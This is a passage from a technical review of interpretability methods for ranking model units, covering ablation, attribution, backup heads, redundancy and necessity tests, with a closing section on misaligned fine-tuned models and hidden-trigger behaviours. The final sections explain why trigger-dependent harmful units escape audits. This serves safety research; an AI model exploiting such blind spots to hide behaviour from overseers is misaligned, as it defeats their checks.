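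Interactions with the rest of the network can also change the ranking of single units. Without them, removing a unit from the original run would have the same effect as restoring it in the reference run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads both ways and compared the results. The rank correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the contrasting prompts differ in one word. It was only 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium for identifying who receives an object, where the contrasting prompt uses different names. They prove that a unit's interaction with the rest of the network is small when the two prompts produce similar activations, or when the later layers are nearly linear between them. Single scores are therefore safer to use when the prompts differ only slightly.

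### Faithfulness and circuit completeness

The two measures from the subject-verb experiment on Llama 3.1 apply to any selected set. Each is a share of the gap in the output measure between the intact model and the model with every candidate unit ablated. Faithfulness is the share that remains when only the selected units are intact (ideally 1), and circuit completeness is the share that remains when only the selected units are ablated (ideally 0). Mueller and colleagues prefer a ratio to a plain difference because a ratio gives 0 and 1 fixed meanings.

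The four-unit network shows why both numbers are necessary.

| Selected set | Faithfulness | Circuit completeness |
|---|---|---|
| h1, h2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h1, h2, h3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| h1, h3, h4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all four | 1 | 0 |

The set of h1, h2 and h3 reproduces the whole output, but removing it leaves half of the output intact because h4 takes over from h3. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network of this shape and proves the general rule. The smallest faithful circuit contains every member of each AND gate but only one of each OR gate, whereas the smallest circuit whose removal stops the behaviour contains every member of each OR gate but only one of each AND gate. A method that looks for small, faithful circuits will therefore tend to discard backups such as h4.

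To fix this, they search twice, once by noising and once by denoising. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find have additive effects. The two searches need comparable cut-offs, because otherwise an additive connection can pass one and fail the other.

Circuit completeness can also be negative. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of the 26 heads in the known circuit for identifying who receives an object, and the logit difference fell by about 4.7. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, which gives a circuit completeness of about −0.3 with heads as the candidates. When the circuit's activations are replaced, the other 118 heads together push the output towards the wrong name, so replacing them too raises the logit difference.

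### Redundancy in trained networks

The clearest measurements of redundancy come from small networks. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained four-layer transformers to sort lists of numbers, then ablated two components in each network that had large gradients but little individual effect. Removing one component lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing both lowered it by 43.8 points. In one of the ten networks, removing either component alone slightly raised accuracy, but removing both reduced it from 73% to zero. Ye reports a ratio of 14 between the joint drop and the average single drop. The joint drop was about seven times the sum of the two single drops.

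The amount of redundancy varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models answer questions about an image that contradicts the model's prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed many answers, but 85.5% of those answers did not change when any single head was removed. In PaliGemma 3B the share was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

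Part of this apparent redundancy comes from measuring only whether the answer changes. An answer changes only when the logit difference crosses zero, so ten heads that each supply a tenth of the difference all look unnecessary when removed one at a time. In the same study, removing a single head still lowered the logit difference by 0.2 to 1.7. A continuous output measure would have detected these heads, but it can't detect the members of an exact OR gate if they are removed one at a time.

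### Compensation by later layers

Some units become important only after another unit is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that might be expected to encourage backups because it randomly switches off units during training.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing attention heads together in GPT-2 small. Three heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. Removing all three lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

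They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. For example, suppose y = max(h1, h2), with h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and a zero reference. Suppose a third unit has an activation of 1 and no influence on y. The gradient for h2 is zero, and removing h2 alone changes nothing, so h2 ties with the third unit. Integrated gradients also gives h2 a score of zero, because h1 is larger than h2 all along the straight line from the reference. But once h1 is gone, removing h2 lowers y from 1 to 0. The Shapley value gives h2 a score of 0.5, because h2 is restored before h1 in half of the orders.

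Gong and colleagues therefore measure every candidate twice:

growth = size of the unit's effect after removing the main set − size of its effect before.

Ranking heads by growth identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. Two exact ablations per candidate are too slow for millions of neurons, but Gong and colleagues got nearly the same AUROC, 0.938, with a faster method. They computed a gradient score before and after removing the main heads and ranked by the difference.

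To test whether the candidate backup heads compensate, the researchers removed the three main heads and held the eight highest-ranked candidates at their original outputs, which prevented those candidates from compensating. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Growth agreed with measured compensation in eleven of twelve other cases, but the average agreement was only 0.12. The method requires a main set to start from, so it can't find backups for a mechanism that nobody has identified.

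### Counterweights

It is tempting to think of a backup as a part that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it is already at work. They varied an important neuron's activation gradually while models judged statements true or false. Let λ be 1 when the neuron has its original activation, −1 when it has its value from the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. Within this range, a later unit's contribution to the right answer was close to a straight line:

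contribution = b + γ·λ,

where b and γ are constants for that unit and kind of statement. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, which pushes against the important neuron. Suppose b = 0.5 and γ = −0.5. The unit contributes 0 in the intact model, 0.5 at the halfway point and 1 after full replacement. It looks like a dormant backup, but its response to the neuron has been the same all along. With γ = −1.5, it would contribute −1 in the intact model. A ranking by signed score would then put it at the bottom, while a ranking by absolute value might include it.

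Of 81 later units in four models, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at other values with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. Their account also explains some of the disagreement between kinds of ablation, because ablating to zero and ablating to the average correspond to different values of λ on different prompts.

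Normalisation is another source of compensation. Removing a head can make the numbers in the running list smaller overall, and normalisation, which divides by their overall size, then enlarges every other contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimated that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, while Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. In GPT-2 small, normalisation did not create the backups. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scale fixed, their AUROC rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

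### Units that matter only together

An April 2026 study tested whether a ranking by individual scores leaves out units that matter mainly in combination. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, worked with cross-layer transcoders. These are separately trained networks that replace a model's feed-forward blocks, and each of their latents can write to several later layers. The researchers ranked latents by attribution and kept the top 50, 100 or 200 on each prompt. They then reconsidered latents near the cut-off, using the formula

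synergy(a, b) = R(a and b) − R(a) − R(b),

where R is how much of the output measure the latents recover. An AND gate has positive synergy, because restoring one member recovers nothing and restoring both recovers everything. Each latent near the cut-off was paired with eight latents well above it, and a positive median synergy raised its score.

The table gives the average faithfulness on the task of identifying who receives an object.

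| Latents kept | Llama-3.2-1B, attribution | With synergy | Gemma-2-2B, attribution | With synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Synergy improved the shortest lists slightly and made no difference to lists of 200 latents. Results were similar when measured by divergence from the original model's output. With synergy, 50 latents matched that output about as closely as 75 chosen by attribution alone. These gains probably understate the problem, because the method reconsiders only latents near the cut-off and excludes those that score almost nothing alone.

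One latent that the method added to the list responds to words beginning with J. It had positive synergy with a later latent for given names, which suggests that the first letter helps the model recognise a name such as Jacob. Its synergy with a latent for "Jacob" was negative, as expected if the two carry overlapping evidence.

Exact ablation was a poor guide to medium-sized effects in these transcoders. On average, only 185 latents in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect when the researchers ablated them one at a time, so its ranking was essentially random after about 200th place. Attribution gave the remaining latents distinct scores and produced better long lists.

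In other networks, ablating units together has less effect than the sum of their single effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated groups of three latents in a model of biological cells. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of 5,000 cases and larger in 0.14%. The paper calls this redundancy, but it is the opposite of the pattern for backup heads, where joint removal does more damage than the sum. In a network like this, single scores would rarely miss an important group, but adding them up would overstate the group's effect.

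### Necessity and matched random sets

Removing any large set of units damages a network, so a fall in performance alone is weak evidence that the selected units matter. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the selected set with a random set of the same size and the same mixture of unit types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the selected set) / accuracy of the intact model.

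Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. If its accuracy falls to 80% without the random set of units and to 35% without the selected set, necessity is (0.80 − 0.35)/0.90 = 0.5.

They applied this test to six tasks and five models. For each prompt they selected the highest-scoring 10% of units, and a task's circuit contained the units selected on at least half of its prompts. Circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks passed the test on most tasks, but they weren't specific to those tasks. With IG-inputs as the score, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of neurons were specific, since removing one hurt performance on its own task far more than on the others.

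The choice of score affected which units were selected more than the task did. For heads and blocks, the IG-inputs and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared units divided by units in either circuit), compared with 0.56 between the IG-inputs circuits for two different tasks. Passing a necessity test therefore doesn't show that a circuit is the only good one for the task.

A stricter control removes random groups of units that match the selected ones in the damage they cause as well as in size. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and change in output. Removing these groups identified the known backups with an AUROC of only 0.40, so the backups responded to the loss of the main heads and not to damage in general.

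Another test is to remove the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models for circuits that represent whether something is alive, and the second search found no circuit with meaningful faithfulness. The paper notes that there could still be a backup circuit that is spread over many connections or appears on different data.

Whether units seem necessary may depend on the mixture of prompts used in the test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) identified three connections that seemed indispensable for a model to work out who receives an object. Removing them from known circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded them found no circuit more than 80% accurate. But when the researchers split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately, they found accurate circuits that did not include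 the three connections and used less than 3.5% of all connections.

### Six neurons behind the word after "an"

In November 2026, Shilov and colleagues ran tests of this kind on thousands of groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They formed the groups, which they call communities, the same way as in their comparison of eight scores, but from ten million prompts instead of one million. They then tested communities of up to 128 neurons on another ten million prompts.

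A community passes on a given prompt if there is a set of layers for which all three of these conditions hold, where D is the divergence from the original output:

- Removing the community's neurons in those layers gives D ≥ 0.7.
- Removing all feed-forward neurons in those layers gives D ≥ 0.7.
- Keeping only the community's neurons in those layers gives D ≤ 0.2.

The second condition excludes layers that contribute nothing, because any group of neurons in such a layer would appear sufficient. In the last two tests, the researchers also keep a few "always on" neurons, which rank near the top on more than a fifth of prompts.

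One community has six neurons, each in a different layer, and promotes words that begin with a vowel when a prompt ends in "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 such prompts, whether or not the community had passed on them.

| Intervention in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
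| Keep only the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top word initially had an average probability of 0.57, so removing the six neurons usually changed the prediction. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model switched from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers therefore produced nearly all of the relevant effect. As with the heads in GPT-2 small, removing only the important units did more damage than removing nearly everything.

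The six neurons are also highly redundant. On 100 prompts where the community passed, the researchers removed all other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones, then tried every subset of the six.

| Community neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only the strongest, in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| The strongest and one in layer 5 | 0.07 |
| The four others, without those two | 0.65 |
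| None | 4.56 |

The strongest of the six neurons produces most of the effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group changes little. Ranking neurons by the effect of removing each one would have given all six scores near zero. They were still selected using the gradient score, probably in part because each neuron was compared only with others in its own layer. Not all groups are this redundant. In a community that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

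Communities like these explain only a small share of the model's predictions. At least one community passed the tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of the test prompts. The share fell to 8.7% when a single community had to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. These explanations are also partial, because the tests cover only what some layers contribute at the last token. Many communities have simple functions. Of those the researchers classified, 42% complete common phrases, and under 4% perform retrieval or computation.

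### From attribution to steering at OpenAI

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, whose December 2025 study at OpenAI used attribution to debug misaligned models, validated their list differently. Their method goes from a score to a test in five steps:

1. Find prompts on which a model sometimes misbehaves, and sample one bad and one good completion for each. They collected 35 pairs from the model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. A second model, which sometimes validated a user's beliefs in an undesirable way, supplied 148 pairs.
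2. Score every latent direction d at every token of the prompt with the first-order estimate, −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d), where a is the layer's activation, ā its average and g the gradient of the completion's loss. The minus sign makes the score positive if the direction made the completion more likely.
3. Average over the prompt's tokens and subtract the good completion's score from the bad one's.
4. Average over all pairs and keep the 100 latents with the largest differences.
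5. Steer with each of these latents, and have another model, GPT-5, grade the new completions.

Suppose a direction's activation is 3 above average, and its gradient is −0.2 for the bad completion's loss and 0.1 for the good one's. The scores are 0.6 and −0.3, so the difference is 0.9. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activation factor is the same and the difference comes entirely from the gradients. This also means the score ignores latents that become active only while the model writes its answer.

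The score can also credit an inactive latent for a signal that comes from other latents, because it uses the layer's activation along the latent's direction rather than the latent's own activation. For example, if the layer's activation is (3, 0) and an inactive latent has the direction (0.8, 0.6), the projection is 2.4.

In the steering test, suppressing many of the selected latents made the misaligned model behave better, and adding many of them made a separate, well-behaved model behave worse. Random latents provided a range for comparison. One latent ranked first for both misalignment and undesirable validation, and was also the strongest for steering. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers call it the "provocative" feature because its output direction points towards words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable".

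For both the health model and undesirable validation, the attribution list contained more latents that could steer behaviour than a list chosen by activation difference, and the average effect was larger. Selection by activation difference also requires two closely related models, while attribution needs only one. The researchers expect attribution's advantage to grow when fine-tuning changes many behaviours, because most differences in activation will then be unrelated to the misbehaviour.

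Steering is a useful check because it measures behaviour in new completions and doesn't rely on the first-order estimate. But it tests one latent at a time, and shows what that latent can cause when added or suppressed at a chosen strength. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not report the effect of ablating all 100 latents together, a figure for faithfulness or circuit completeness, or a comparison of the scores with exact ablations. The study is therefore good evidence that the list contains useful latents, but not that it contains the whole cause of the misbehaviour.

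Some of the missing tests would be easy to run. For example, one could ablate all 100 latents on new prompts, sample completions, and compare the rate of misbehaviour with the rate after ablating 100 random latents of similar activity. If most of the misbehaviour remained, part of the cause would be outside the list.

### What a ranking can miss in safety work

Backups make a dangerous ability harder to remove. If the ability resembled name copying in GPT-2 small, removing the three most important heads would leave almost all of it in place. One remedy is to recompute the scores after each removal, as Gong and colleagues do, and to measure how much of the behaviour remains.

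Units that matter only on inputs nobody sampled are harder to find. For example, a model might behave well unless a particular phrase appears, with its harmful behaviour measured by M = 5·h, where h is a unit's activation and is zero without the phrase. If no sampled prompt contains the phrase, the activation and its average are both zero, so gradient times change in activation is also zero. Ablating the unit has no effect on these prompts, whether or not other units are ablated with it. A circuit that leaves the unit out can have a faithfulness of exactly 1, so more careful measurement on the same prompts cannot reveal it.

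The gradient alone would be 5, so a search for units that could cause harm might find this one. But if the harm requires two currently silent units to be active together, as in M = 5·h1·h2, both gradients are also zero. A researcher can activate a dormant backup by removing the main units, but to activate units that depend on a hidden trigger, they have to find the right input.

A large sample helps only with behaviours that occur often enough. A random sample of 35 prompts has a 5% chance of completely missing a behaviour that occurs on 8.2% of prompts, by the formula given for repeated evaluation. With 148 prompts, the same chance applies to a behaviour that occurs on 2.0% of prompts, and with ten million, to one that occurs on three in ten million. However, Shilov and colleagues link two neurons only if they appear together on at least five prompts, so a single occurrence is not enough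 for their method. They list a shortage of relevant prompts as one reason the method can miss a mechanism. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the inputs the model will later receive, so it doesn't cover a phrase that an attacker has chosen because it is rare.

Attribution from paired completions also needs examples of the misbehaviour. If a model never misbehaves during sampling, there are no bad completions to score.

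Ordinary variation between prompts can also leave units out of a circuit. In Li and Subramani's neuron circuits, the neurons selected on at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of the neurons selected on a typical prompt. The task's circuit will therefore omit most of the neurons that score high on a new prompt, even one of a familiar kind.

A ranking can be poor even when it is computed on the right inputs. Ye trained networks on short sequences, then measured both gradients and ablation effects on longer ones. In networks that reversed a sequence, removing the components that gradients had most underrated lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points, compared with 10 for the most overrated ones. Ye scored each component by the size of the gradient for its weights, not by an attribution score for its activations, so the figures don't directly apply to attribution rankings. They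 are still a reason to test some low-ranked units on unusual inputs, as well as the top-ranked ones.
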